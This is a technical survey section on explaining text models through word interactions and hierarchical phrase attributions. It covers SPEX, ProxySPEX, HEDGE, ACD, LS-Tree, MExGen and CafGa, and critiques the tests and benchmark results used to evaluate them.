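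A second test stays closer to the original text by removing only the few words or sentences that a method ranks as most influential, then measuring the change in the output. SPEX again outperformed the methods that don't model interactions on long inputs. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction was between exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

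Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to study an error by GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model. They changed the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the people on the track, and asked whether it was true that one should not pull the lever. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the two occurrences of "trolley" the most negative scores. SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. This hypothesis is more specific than one based on the SHAP scores, but Kang and colleagues did not test it by changing those four words together.

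### ProxySPEX and its successor

Tens of thousands of runs per text take too much compute for large models. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of runs by also assuming that large interactions come with smaller ones inside them. If "never", "fails" and "impress" interact, for example, some of the pairs among them probably do too. They checked this on 20 examples from film reviews and image captioning, after running SPEX until its R² exceeded 0.9. When they removed each member in turn from the strongest interactions, the remaining set was also among the strongest interactions more than 80% of the time on average.

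ProxySPEX masks words at random and trains gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones, to predict the model's outputs. A tree that splits first on "never" and then on "fails" can represent their interaction. The method extracts the Fourier coefficients directly from the trees and keeps the largest, and about 200 were enough. It assumes that words that interact also have effects individually or in smaller groups. This matters because trees grow greedily. A tree is unlikely to split on "never" unless that split immediately improves its predictions, so it can miss an interaction that lacks these smaller effects. In simulations with such interactions, the trees did poorly.

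On film reviews and image captions, ProxySPEX matched the R² of SPEX with about a tenth of the model runs. Over four datasets, its predictions were roughly 15% to 25% more accurate than those of LASSO, a linear regression that gives most words a weight of zero. The advantage grew with more runs, because LASSO stopped improving. With these smaller numbers of runs, SPEX beat LASSO at finding influential words only on film reviews. The paper is inconsistent about which Llama models answered the questions, so anyone repeating the HotpotQA and DROP results would first have to find out which models were used.

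A 2026 successor, ProxySHAP, also fits trees to masked outputs. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, identify two weaknesses in ProxySPEX. Extracting Fourier coefficients takes time that grows exponentially with the depth of a tree, and the resulting scores describe the trees, not the model. ProxySHAP calculates the interaction indices from the trees directly, in time proportional to their size. It can then estimate the interactions in the errors that the trees make and add them as a correction:

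$$I(v) = I(\hat v) + I(v-\hat v)$$

Here $\hat v$ is the trees' prediction. The equation is exact, but the last term must be estimated from a limited number of runs. The variance of this estimate (its average squared random error) can grow in proportion to $n^{k-1}$ for interactions of k ≥ 2 units, so the correction may add more error than it removes. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 units. For a text of several hundred words, the uncorrected version is usually the better choice, even though it keeps any errors the trees make.

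Across 54 datasets, including some with language models, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX with both few and many runs. Many of the datasets were tables with a set of trees as the model being explained. This favours a tree-based method, but ProxySHAP also had lower errors for transformers. For most models that were not sets of trees, Thies and colleagues could compute exact interactions only up to 25 units, so the size of the improvement is less certain for long texts than for the datasets on average.

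### Do only a few interactions matter?

Two papers support the assumption that SPEX depends on. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions nearly reproduced language models' outputs on all masked versions of a prompt. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) also found a small set of strong interactions and many negligible ones, in samples of 20 prompts for each model and dataset. It cites a proof that interactions are sparse under certain conditions. One condition is that very large sets of words have no joint effect, so the proof assumes part of what a user would want to know.

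Even a small percentage of subsets can be too many to read. Ten units have 1,024 subsets, and 3% of those is about 31. Twenty units have over a million subsets, and 3% of those is about 31,000. SPEX typically recovered far fewer coefficients, between 80 and 150, for reviews of more than 32 words.

The SPEX results give mixed support for the assumption. Around 100 coefficients predicted most of the variation for film reviews, but for DROP, R² stayed between 0.48 and 0.67, leaving a third to a half of the variation unexplained. The unexplained part could come from many small interactions, from interactions of more than five words, which SPEX is not set up to find, or from too few runs. Repeating the search with many more masks would help to separate these explanations. If R² still levelled off well below 1, the assumption would be in doubt for that task.

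Some simple functions violate the assumption that interactions are sparse. If a classifier outputs 1 whenever at least half of 20 key words are present, each of the 190 pairs has the same Shapley-Taylor score of 1/190, so no short list of pairs can describe the classifier. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail when interactions are not sparse.

The choice of units also affects how sparse the interactions are. With "helpful" as one unit, the toy model has two non-zero Fourier coefficients. With two pieces it has four. If the tokenizer cut the word into four pieces and the classifier needed all of them, the model would have 16 coefficients, each 1/16 in size. The classifier treats the full word the same way in all three cases, but the search becomes harder because one strong interaction turns into many weak ones. The text experiments with SPEX and ProxySPEX avoided this by masking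 whole words or sentences.

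## Building a tree of words and phrases

A hierarchical explanation shows how small groups of words combine into larger ones, which a list of strong interactions doesn't. It is a tree with single words at the bottom, the whole text at the top and a score for each span in between. Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, give the example "a waste of good performance", which a sentiment classifier labels as negative. LIME's word scores highlight "waste" but don't show how the classifier used "good", a word that normally favours the positive label. In a tree for an LSTM, "of good" has a positive score and the larger span "waste of good" has a negative one, so the reader can see that "good" had a positive effect, which "waste" then outweighed.

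Trees can also show why two models disagree. BERT correctly labelled a review containing "not a bad" as positive, while an LSTM labelled it negative. BERT's tree has "not a bad" as a positive phrase near the top. The LSTM's tree has no such phrase, and "bad" pushes the prediction towards negative.

A 20-word text has 210 continuous spans, but a tree that joins two parts at a time contains only 39 of them. The resulting attributions therefore depend on which spans the tree includes as well as how they are scored.

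### Merging words from the bottom up

Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, build the tree by extending phrases one word at a time. Their method, agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), works as follows for text:

1. Give every word its contextual decomposition score, which estimates what the word contributes by itself, and put the words in a queue with the highest scores first.
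2. Move the groups at or near the front of the queue into the tree.
3. For each group just moved, form new candidates by adding the word immediately before or after it.
4. Rank each candidate by its own score minus the score of the group it came from, and put it in the queue.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the tree includes every word.

Singh and colleagues call the difference in step 4 an interaction score, but it also includes the added word's own effect. In the earlier example, extending "bad" (−2) to "not bad" (+1) raises the score by 3, while the interaction is 3.5. If "film" scores 0, "great" scores 3 and "great film" scores 3, extending "film" to "great film" also raises the score by 3, although the two words don't interact. A phrase can therefore enter the tree early just because it contains a strong word.

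In one film review, ACD identified "a great ensemble cast" as positive and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" as negative, which matches their meanings. The LSTM's error appeared only in the span combining the two phrases, which scored as positive. Word scores could not have located the error there.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people tell a good model from a worse one. They damaged an LSTM by shuffling 25% of its weights, which lowered its accuracy on film reviews from 85.8% to 79.8%. Eleven graduate students saw explanations from both versions and judged which model was more accurate. They did better than guessing only with ACD and plain contextual decomposition, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant, so the benefit may not have come from the tree. The students also ranked ACD as the explanation that most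 increased their trust in the model. That comparison used only correct predictions, so it can't show whether ACD would also make people trust wrong ones.

### Splitting the text from the top down

HEDGE, the method of Chen, Zheng and Ji, builds the tree from the top down. It starts with the whole text as one span and cuts it where the two resulting parts interact least. It then considers every possible cut in both parts, chooses one by the same rule, and continues until only single words remain. A text of n words takes n − 1 cuts.

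HEDGE measures the interaction between two neighbouring parts with the Shapley interaction index, using the current spans as units. The full index would require too many model runs, so HEDGE includes only the two parts and m neighbouring spans. The model output is the probability of the predicted label when padding replaces everything outside the chosen spans. In the experiments, m was 2, which gives four possible contexts, with weights of 1/3 for no neighbours, 1/6 for each neighbour alone and 1/3 for both. Each context needs four outputs, so evaluating a cut takes at most 16 runs.

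Without reusing results, HEDGE evaluates 190 cuts for a 20-word text, which takes up to 3,040 model runs. A 200-word text takes up to about 318,000 runs. Reusing earlier outputs lowers these totals considerably, because most spans and their neighbours stay the same from one step to the next.

The approximation assumes that words interact mainly with their neighbours. Near the end, when most spans are single words, HEDGE decides where to cut by running the classifier on about four words surrounded by padding. If a distant "but" changes how the classifier treats a phrase, the effect does not appear in these runs. A larger m would help, but each additional neighbour doubles the number of contexts.

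Another weakness of the formula for choosing a cut is that it selects the lowest interaction, not the one closest to zero. Suppose a classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.9 for "dull" alone, 0.9 for "tedious" alone, 0.95 for both and 0.5 for blank text. The interaction is 0.95 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.5 = −0.35. As written, the formula would separate these two words before two words with no interaction, even though each changes how much the other adds to the probability.

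#### Scores that do not add up

HEDGE scores each span by showing it to the classifier alone and subtracting the probability of the strongest other label from that of the predicted label:

$$\psi(s)=f_{\hat y}(s)-\max_{y\neq\hat y}f_y(s)$$

With two labels, a probability of 0.9 gives a score of 0.8, and 0.5 gives 0. Scoring takes little compute because each span in the tree needs only one run.

A parent's score can differ from the sum of its children's scores. Suppose the probability of "negative" is 0.9 for "waste", 0.2 for "of good", 0.9 for "waste of good" and 0.5 for blank text. The two parts score 0.8 and −0.6, which add up to 0.2, but the combined phrase scores 0.8. The tree can therefore show that "good" loses its positive effect in the larger phrase.

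The difference of 0.6 is twice the interaction of the two parts in an otherwise blank text, which is 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3. But HEDGE chooses its cuts by averaging the interaction over several contexts, only one of which is blank text, so the displayed scores don't show why it cut the text where it did. The scores of two parts can add up almost exactly to their parent's even when the parts interact strongly with their neighbours present.

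Chen, Zheng and Ji also tried building trees from the bottom up with the same interaction score, but report that this worked less well. In the "waste of good" example, the bottom-up tree joined "waste" and "good" only at the top. They explain that the bottom of a tree has more units, which makes the estimated interactions less accurate, and that early mistakes carry over into every later merge. They give one example sentence and no numbers, so it is uncertain whether splitting works better in general.

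### How well HEDGE performs

The deletion test removes the 20% of words with the highest scores and measures how far the probability of the predicted label falls. HEDGE had the best results for all three classifiers on the short reviews of SST and on IMDB, a set of much longer film reviews. The table shows part of these results:

| Method | LSTM, SST | CNN, SST | BERT, SST | BERT, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
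| Single-word removal | 0.441 | 0.434 | 0.464 | 0.335 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.450 | 0.487 | 0.462 | 0.355 |
| LIME | 0.444 | 0.473 | 0.134 | 0.060 |
| HEDGE | 0.458 | 0.494 | 0.479 | 0.411 |

For BERT on SST, HEDGE beat single-word removal by only 0.015, and single-word removal sometimes did better when the test deleted fewer words. More importantly, the test used only the word scores at the bottom of the tree. HEDGE computes these by running the classifier on one word at a time, so cutting the text at random would have given the same results. The test therefore supports the scoring formula but provides no evidence about the tree.

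Another group's results are less favourable. *Local Interpretation of Transformer Based on Linear Decomposition* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compared token scores on RoBERTa, again by deleting the top 20%. On SST-2, the probability fell by 44.3 percentage points with HEDGE and 53.3 with single-token removal. On IMDB, HEDGE produced the larger drop, 65.1 points against 59.7. This reversal makes sense because removing one token from a long review changes little when other tokens carry the same evidence. ACD reached only 8.9 points on SST-2, close to the 5.7 for random scores, and failed on IMDB because numerical errors accumulated.

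#### The cohesion test

Chen, Zheng and Ji designed a separate test for phrases. They remove the words of the highest-scoring span in the tree and put each one back at a random position in the text. They repeat this 100 times and average the drop in the probability of the predicted label. If the classifier relied on the phrase as a unit, scattering its words should lower that probability.

| Method and classifier | SST | IMDB |
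|---|---|---|
| HEDGE, BERT | 0.124 | 0.103 |
| HEDGE, LSTM | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| HEDGE, CNN | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| ACD, LSTM | 0.015 | 0.038 |

BERT's scores are much higher than those of the other classifiers, which suggests that it makes more use of word order. HEDGE's lead over ACD on the LSTM is small, and span length could explain it, because longer spans have more words to scatter and the test doesn't control for this. Scattering random spans of the same length would control for it, and would also show how much of BERT's drop comes from disordered text in general.

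#### Guessing the classifier's answer

In a human study by Chen, Zheng and Ji, nine annotators saw the top word or phrase (up to five words) from each explanation of 100 IMDB reviews and guessed the classifier's prediction. For the LSTM, the guesses matched the prediction in 89% of cases with HEDGE, 85% with LIME, 82% with single-word removal, 78% with sampled Shapley values and 68% with ACD. HEDGE's lead over LIME, about four reviews in 100, could easily be due to chance.

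The task also suits HEDGE well because its top phrase is the one that makes the classifier most confident when shown alone, and the annotators saw it alone too. Success at this task therefore doesn't show that the phrase determined the prediction for the full review. The annotators guessed correctly only 75% of the time with HEDGE explanations of BERT, although BERT was the most accurate of the three classifiers.

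### Joining words that are not adjacent

ACD and HEDGE use only continuous spans, so unlike ArchDetect, they cannot group distant words. *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a review in which "courage" and "is inspiring" belong together but have other words between them. The problem is worse when a classifier compares two sentences, because the important words may be in different sentences.

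Their method starts with single words and repeatedly merges the two groups that interact most, wherever they are. It can use any ordinary attribution method, and measures how much the score of each group changes when the other is absent:

$$\phi_{ij}=\big|A(g_i)-A_{-g_j}(g_i)\big|+\big|A(g_j)-A_{-g_i}(g_j)\big|$$

Here A(g) is the attribution score of group g, and the subscript shows which group is missing. If A measures the effect of removing a group, both terms equal the size of the interaction between the two groups with all the other words present, so $\phi_{ij}$ is twice that size. HEDGE instead measures interactions in a mostly blank text. The two approaches can therefore give different results even for neighbouring tokens, such as "help" and "##ful" in the toy model, whose interaction changed sign when "not" was present.

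With removal scores, a text of n words requires (n − 1)² interaction scores, or 361 for 20 words. Each score takes about three model runs, but storing earlier outputs avoids about half of those runs. The resulting groups can overlap visually, as when a group contains the first and last words of a sentence, so instead of an ordinary tree, Ju and colleagues draw a diagram in which each row shows only the newest group and its score.

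The tests used BERT with SST-2 and with MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Averaged over eight versions of the deletion test, the probability fell by 63.6 percentage points with trees built from removal scores, compared with 52.5 for the same scores without a tree. The drop was 68.5 points with trees built from LIME and 62.5 with LIME alone. It was 54.7 for HEDGE and 47.9 for ACD.

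Unlike the earlier HEDGE test, this one deleted whole groups in order of their scores, skipping any group larger than the number of words still to be deleted. That makes it a fairer test of hierarchical explanations, but it favours removal scores, which already measure the effect of deleting a group. Ju and colleagues acknowledge this bias.

Ju and colleagues also compared their trees with two simpler kinds. Merging only adjacent groups gave worse results on both datasets, which supports joining distant words. Merging groups at random gave slightly better results than no tree on SST-2 but almost no improvement on MNLI. On short reviews, some of the benefit may therefore come from having groups to choose from, whether or not the groups are meaningful. They did not run a human study, so it is unclear whether readers can use groups of scattered words.

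### Faster construction with the Poincaré method

PE, the 2024 Poincaré method from Chen and colleagues, also joins distant words but takes less time to find them. It places the words in hyperbolic space, where the available room grows exponentially with distance from the centre. Trees fit well there because their number of branches can also grow exponentially.

PE trains two projections from BERT's internal states into this space. In one, texts lie close to a point that represents their label. In the other, a word's distance from the centre reflects its depth in a grammatical tree. The method then calculates a cost for joining words j and k:

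$$e_{jk}=-\tilde\phi(j,k)+\alpha_1 d(j,k)+\frac{\alpha_2}{2}\,(r_j+r_k)$$

The first term is the joint contribution of the two words, which PE estimates by removal. The distance d comes from the label projection, and r is a word's distance from the centre in the grammar projection. PE repeatedly makes the join with the lowest value, much as standard algorithms find the shortest network connecting a set of points. In "lacking the slightest bit of wit or charm", it first joined "slightest" and "wit", then added "lacking".

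On Yelp reviews, PE took 2.2 seconds on average to build a tree, compared with 16.2 and 20.4 seconds for the two versions of Ju and colleagues' method and 70.3 seconds for HEDGE. For long texts, PE's running time grows roughly with n² log n, while the paper estimates n³ for the other methods. PE's times don't include training the projections, which every new classifier requires.

The evidence that PE gives better explanations is weaker than the evidence that it is faster. In PE's deletion test, removing 20% of the words from Rotten Tomatoes film reviews lowered the probability by 0.352 with PE, 0.195 with Ju and colleagues' LIME version and 0.134 with HEDGE. But Ju and colleagues, also using BERT, reported drops of 0.619 for their LIME version and 0.441 for HEDGE on SST-2, which consists of sentences from Rotten Tomatoes reviews. Each method's results differ more between the two papers than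 the methods differ from one another within either paper. Someone would have to run all the methods on the same classifier and texts to settle the ranking. PE's deletion test used word scores, so it did not test the tree.

PE uses grammar, but a projection can recover grammatical structure from BERT's internal states even if the classifier doesn't use that structure to predict the label. Part of PE's tree may therefore describe the language of the review instead of the reasons for the prediction.

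### Trees from a parser

One can also take the whole tree from a parser, a program that analyses grammar, and use the classifier only to score it. Chen and Jordan (2019), in *LS-Tree*, run the classifier once for each node of a parse tree, with only that node's words present. They then look for word scores ψ that come as close as possible to reproducing the outputs at all the nodes:

$$\min_\psi\sum_{S\in\text{tree}}\Big[v(S)-\sum_{i\in S}\psi_i\Big]^2$$

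The interaction at a node is the change in the scores of its words when the calculation includes that node's own output but leaves out all larger phrases that contain it. If the classifier only adds up the effects of words, every phrase has an interaction of zero.

In the "not bad" example again, the words have separate outputs of −0.5 and −2 and a joint output of +1. Fitting only the single words gives them scores of −0.5 and −2. Including the phrase in the fit changes these to 0.67 and −0.83. Each score rises by 1.17, and the signed interaction at the phrase is the total increase, 2.33. The word scores don't add up to 1, because LS-Tree finds the best fit across the tree and does not require completeness.

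A parser gives every model the same phrases, so models can be compared. On SST, phrases containing "but" had 2.15 times the average interaction for BERT, 1.69 times for a CNN and 1.50 times for an LSTM. LS-Tree also exposed a less desirable pattern in BERT, where "not" alone had 4.38 times the average score but the phrase containing it had only 1.71 times. Chen and Jordan suggest that words like "not" are unevenly distributed between positive and negative reviews, so classifiers learn to treat them as evidence in themselves.

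Mosca, Demirtürk and colleagues (2022), in *GrammarSHAP*, also take phrases from a parser, but score them with an adapted version of SHAP.

#### SHAP's partition explainer

The partition explainer in the SHAP library accepts any tree from the user. By default, it uses a grouping from the masker, the component that hides parts of the text. The explainer works down the tree and divides each group's credit between its two parts, which produces Owen values. With a balanced tree, the number of model runs needed for exact calculation grows with the square of the number of tokens rather than exponentially.

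The explainer can also stop before it reaches single tokens. According to SHAP's *Partition explainer* documentation, it often assigns credit to whole groups of tokens when the number of runs is limited. This works well for text because a score for a continuous phrase is easy to understand.

The three approaches describe "not bad" quite differently, even when the text contains nothing else:

| Method | "not" | "bad" | "not bad" |
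|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring each span alone, as HEDGE does | −0.5 | −2 | +1 |
| LS-Tree | +0.67 | −0.83 | interaction of +2.33 |
| SHAP's partition explainer | +1.25 | −0.25 | +1 |

The first row shows the reversal most clearly. For simplicity, it uses the raw outputs instead of HEDGE's difference between labels. The last row is the only one where the word scores add up to the phrase score, but this makes "bad" look almost neutral. SHAP suits users who need to divide the whole output among the words, and scoring each span alone is better for seeing how the meaning changes.

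#### Grammatical phrases or the model's own groups

A parser's tree contains phrases that readers recognise, and errors in the interaction estimates don't change it. But it can only show groups that the grammar allows. In "a waste of good performance", a parser would normally join "good" to "performance" before joining either to "waste", so the span "waste of good", which HEDGE ranked as most important, would never appear.

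This could mean that the parser's tree doesn't match how the classifier works, or that HEDGE made an arbitrary cut. None of these studies shows which, because they change the tree and the scoring method together. A direct comparison would score parser trees, HEDGE trees and random trees with the same formula, then delete each tree's top phrases of a fixed length. Until that is done, a parser's tree is the safer choice for comparing models on the same phrases, and a tree derived from the model is more useful for finding unexpected combinations.

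### Which models researchers have tested

Almost all of this evidence comes from small classifiers. Singh and colleagues tested ACD on an LSTM for text, and Chen, Zheng and Ji tested HEDGE on an LSTM, a CNN and BERT. Ju and colleagues used only BERT, as did the PE study. The most advanced model in the LS-Tree study was also BERT.

The closest test on a text generator is Yang and colleagues' experiment with an English-to-German translation model. After deleting the four highest-scoring tokens, they measured drops of 43.6 points with HEDGE's scores, 35.9 with ACD's, 68.8 with scores from single-token removal, and 30.4 with random scores. Both HEDGE and ACD did poorly, though the experiment again tested token scores and not trees.

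No published study appears to have tested ACD, HEDGE, Ju and colleagues' method or PE on a current generative model. SyntaxShap, a related method described in the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), has been tested on generative models including GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, but it scores words, not nested phrases. It uses grammatical trees to decide which words to combine when it calculates a word's influence on the next word. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) includes tests on Phi-3 14B and Qwen2.5 3B, but it scores single tokens.

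HEDGE needs only a model's outputs, so one could run it on a generative model, but its scoring formula would need changes. A sentiment classifier gives a meaningful answer for "waste of good" alone, but a chat model also needs instructions, which would have to stay in place while the method hides parts of the review. The formula also compares the predicted label with the strongest alternative, and a free-form answer has no fixed list of alternatives.

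Each word a model generates depends on both the prompt and the words it has already written. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) distinguishes explanations that score both from those that score only the prompt and hold the earlier output fixed, and warns against reading the first kind as the second. The choice between them determines whether a tree can group a word from the prompt with a word the model wrote.

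## Choosing units for prompts and long documents

The trees in the previous section describe texts of up to a few hundred words. A prompt for a current model may contain a contract, several search results or a long conversation, and the number of units then decides whether anyone can afford the explanation. A prompt of 2,000 tokens may hold about 100 sentences in ten paragraphs. Removing one unit at a time takes one model run per unit, besides the run on the intact prompt, while exact Shapley values need a run for every subset of units:

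| Unit | Number of units (n) | Removing one at a time (n runs) | Exact Shapley values (2ⁿ runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 2,000 | 2,000 | about 10⁶⁰² |
| Sentence | 100 | 100 | about 10³⁰ |
| Paragraph | 10 | 10 | 1,024 |

Each run also takes more compute on a longer prompt, because the model has to read nearly the whole prompt again. If every token of this prompt is removed in turn, the model reads about four million tokens in total, and doubling the prompt's length would quadruple that. With sentences as units, the total is about 200,000. Computing exact Shapley values is infeasible even for 100 sentences, so methods for long prompts sample subsets or limit which units they remove together.

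A second advantage of larger units is that removing them leaves more natural text. Deleting half of a name produces text the model has rarely seen. Deleting a sentence usually leaves a readable document, although a later "it" or "this" may refer to something that was deleted.

### Filling gaps in a template

The simplest way to get suitable units is to let the user define them. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes how Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, does this. The example prompt is "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include". The user writes a template with gaps for the name, city, state, occupation and pronoun, and supplies a replacement for each value, such as "Sarah", "Seattle", "WA", "doctor" and "Her". To remove a unit, Captum puts the replacement in the gap and passes the new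 text to the model. A unit can therefore cover any number of tokens, and its replacement can have a different number.

Treating "Palm Coast" as one unit avoids prompts in which only "Palm" is replaced, leaving the name of a city that doesn't exist. Replacing values separately can still produce odd texts, such as "Seattle, FL" or "Sarah" followed by "his". Captum lets the user group such pairs so that they change together. Grouping the city with the state and the name with the pronoun reduces the number of units from five to three, so exact Shapley values take 8 runs instead of 32.

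Replacements make the prompts more natural, but the scores then depend on which replacements are used. The score of "Palm Coast" measures its effect compared with Seattle, and a comparison with Miami could give a different score. Miglani and colleagues therefore also allow a list of replacements or a function that draws them at random, so that the comparison is with a typical city or name.

They estimated Shapley values for three hobbies in the continuation "playing golf, hiking, and cooking":

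| Unit | Golf | Hiking | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 0.47 | −0.26 | −0.45 |
| Palm Coast | 1.08 | −0.88 | −0.27 |
| FL | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.35 |
| lawyer | 0.76 | −0.20 | 0.03 |
| His | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.26 |

The city contributed most to golf, and the male name and pronoun counted in favour of golf and against cooking. A table of token scores would have made this possible bias harder to see. Units can also be much larger. In a second example, Miglani and colleagues treated each of the four labelled film reviews in a prompt as one unit and asked how each affected the answer "Positive" for a new, favourable review. All four had negative scores, and the lowest, −0.28, belonged to a review labelled positive.

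Templates work with any method that only needs to run the model on altered text. Gradient methods compute a gradient for each token's embedding, so in Captum they return a score for each token. The user can add up the integrated gradients of "Palm" and "Coast", but integrated gradients needs a baseline embedding for every position in the prompt, so it cannot directly use "Seattle" as the baseline for "Palm Coast" if the two names have different numbers of tokens.

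### MExGen: sentences first, then phrases or words

Writing a template by hand is practical for one sentence but not for a news article. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, a method that finds units automatically. It divides the text into sentences or paragraphs, scores them, splits the most important ones into phrases or words, and then scores the resulting mix of units.

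Suppose each of the 100 sentences in the earlier prompt has 15 words, and MExGen splits three of the sentences into words. The first round takes 100 runs if it removes one sentence at a time. The second round has 97 sentences and 45 words, so it takes 142 runs. The total of 242 is about a sixth of the 1,500 runs needed to remove every word separately.

To choose which sentences to split, MExGen first rescales their scores so that the lowest becomes −1 and the highest becomes 1. It then splits each sentence whose rescaled score reaches a threshold and is among the k highest. With a threshold of 1/3, a sentence's original score must be at least two thirds of the way from the lowest to the highest. If four sentences score 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, the cut-off is 0.6, and MExGen splits the last two if k is at least 2.

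This rule saves runs but can overlook important words. Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CafGa*, point out that MExGen may fail to locate important text outside the highest-scoring groups. There are at least three ways this can happen:

- Two sentences state the same fact, so removing either one changes nothing and both score about zero.
- A sentence contains one phrase that supports the output and another that opposes it, and their effects cancel.
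- A sentence strongly opposes the output. Its score is the lowest in the text, so the rule never selects it.

The user can reduce the last two problems by choosing by hand which sentences to split, which MExGen allows. To address the first, the user has to remove both sentences together.

MExGen divides a sentence into phrases using a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on grammatically. Starting from the main word, it turns each branch of at most ten words into a phrase and divides longer branches again in the same way. This can leave single words, so a second pass joins some of them to their neighbours, for instance "to" with "the store".

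#### Turning generated text into a number

An attribution method needs a number to explain, but a summary or an answer is text. If the model's probabilities are available, MExGen uses the average log-probability of the tokens in the original output $y$, given an altered input $x$:

$$S(x)=\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p\,(y_t \mid y_{<t},\,x)$$

Here ℓ is the number of output tokens. Many commercial models return only text. For these models, MExGen generates a new output from each altered input and measures how similar that output is to the original output. One measure, BERTScore, matches the tokens of the two texts by comparing their embeddings. Others compare whole-text embeddings or use a second model to judge whether one text implies the other.

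An example in the paper shows a weakness of comparing answers by text similarity. The original answer is "She was born and raised in Houston". Without the relevant passage, the model replies that the answer is not in the context, and the similarity to the original is 0.01. Removing only the closing words about her rise to fame leaves the answer unchanged. When "and raised" is also removed, the answer becomes "She was born in Houston" and the similarity falls to 0.4. That answer is still correct if the question was where she was born, so the lower score partly reflects a change of wording.

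The choice of measure can change which units look important. For summaries by DistilBART, a small summarisation model, rankings based on BERTScore had an average correlation of 0.58 with rankings based on log-probability, where 1 means identical rankings. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log-probability when it is available, because its explanations did well whichever measure they used to test them.

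#### Deletion tests

The tests covered summaries of news articles from XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail, and answers to questions about Wikipedia paragraphs from SQuAD. For the summaries, MExGen split the chosen sentences into phrases, and for SQuAD it split the top sentence into words. Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured how much the output changed as they removed units, continuing until at least 20% of the tokens were gone. They ranked the units by score per token so that a long sentence would not come first just because of its length.

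MExGen can use several scoring methods. The table compares two of them with SHAP's partition explainer, which received at least as many model runs. C-LIME is a version of LIME that removes no more than three units at once. Higher is better, and the numbers are comparable only within a row:

| Data | Model | C-LIME | Removing one unit | Partition explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | DistilBART | 13.6 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
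| XSUM | Flan-UL2 | 17.2 | 16.7 | 13.7 |
| XSUM | Llama 3 8B | 22.4 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | DistilBART | 13.5 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Llama 3 8B | 26.4 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
| SQuAD | Flan-T5-Large | 62.7 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| SQuAD | Llama 3 8B | 56.4 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

MExGen did better in seven of the eight cases. Removing one unit at a time was nearly as good as C-LIME, so the method that needs the least compute may be enough for many users.

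These results do not show how much of the advantage comes from the units, because the partition explainer uses both different spans and a different scoring method. On DistilBART's XSUM summaries, Monteiro Paes and colleagues also ran Captum's version of LIME with the same units and number of runs as C-LIME, and C-LIME was clearly better, so at least part of C-LIME's advantage there came from how it chose its altered texts.

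Another possibility is to ask the model which parts of the text it used. Monteiro Paes and colleagues numbered the units and asked two models to list the most important ones for their own summaries. With IBM's Granite 3.3 8B and log-probability as the measure, MExGen scored 18.9 on XSUM and the model's own list scored 9.5. With the much larger DeepSeek-V3, the scores on CNN/Daily Mail were closer, at 14.1 and 13.5. The DeepSeek-V3 result used a text-only measure because log-probabilities were unavailable. Granite's scores were also closer on that measure, at 11.9 and 8.9.

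#### What practitioners preferred

In a survey, 88 machine-learning practitioners at one technology company compared explanations of DistilBART summaries. They chose highlighting that showed phrases within the top sentences 56.2% of the time, and highlighting of whole sentences only 43.8% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, so the survey gives no clear evidence that readers prefer phrase-level highlighting.

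The practitioners' judgements also differed from the deletion tests. They thought explanations based on BERTScore described the model better than those based on log-probability (57% to 35%), although log-probability had been more dependable in the tests. They also saw no significant difference between C-LIME and the partition explainer, although C-LIME had beaten it by a wide margin on the same model and dataset. Like other reader judgements, these answers are better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness.

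### Letting the reader draw the boundaries

Boyle and colleagues' tool, CafGa, starts with words, sentences or paragraphs and lets the user make any phrase a separate unit. The user also defines a yes-or-no test of the output, such as whether the answer contains "no". For each altered prompt, CafGa requests ten answers and records the share that pass the test. It then estimates Shapley values for the units.

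In one example, GPT-4o mini had to decide whether to recommend a restaurant to a customer who did not eat raw meat. The restaurant's only dish was steak tartare. The two relevant sentences had high scores, but the user wanted to know whether the model had used the fact that tartare was the only dish. Scoring phrases separately gave high scores to phrases such as "signature and only dish" too.

CafGa displays deletion and insertion curves so that users don't accept an explanation just because it matches their expectations. In the restaurant example, the fidelity score rose from 0.77 to 0.96 after the user divided the sentences. Any good division into smaller units would probably produce some of this improvement, because the test can then remove the decisive words without removing the rest of their sentence. A higher score therefore shows that the new units locate the influence more precisely,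 but not that the user's account of the model's reasoning is right.

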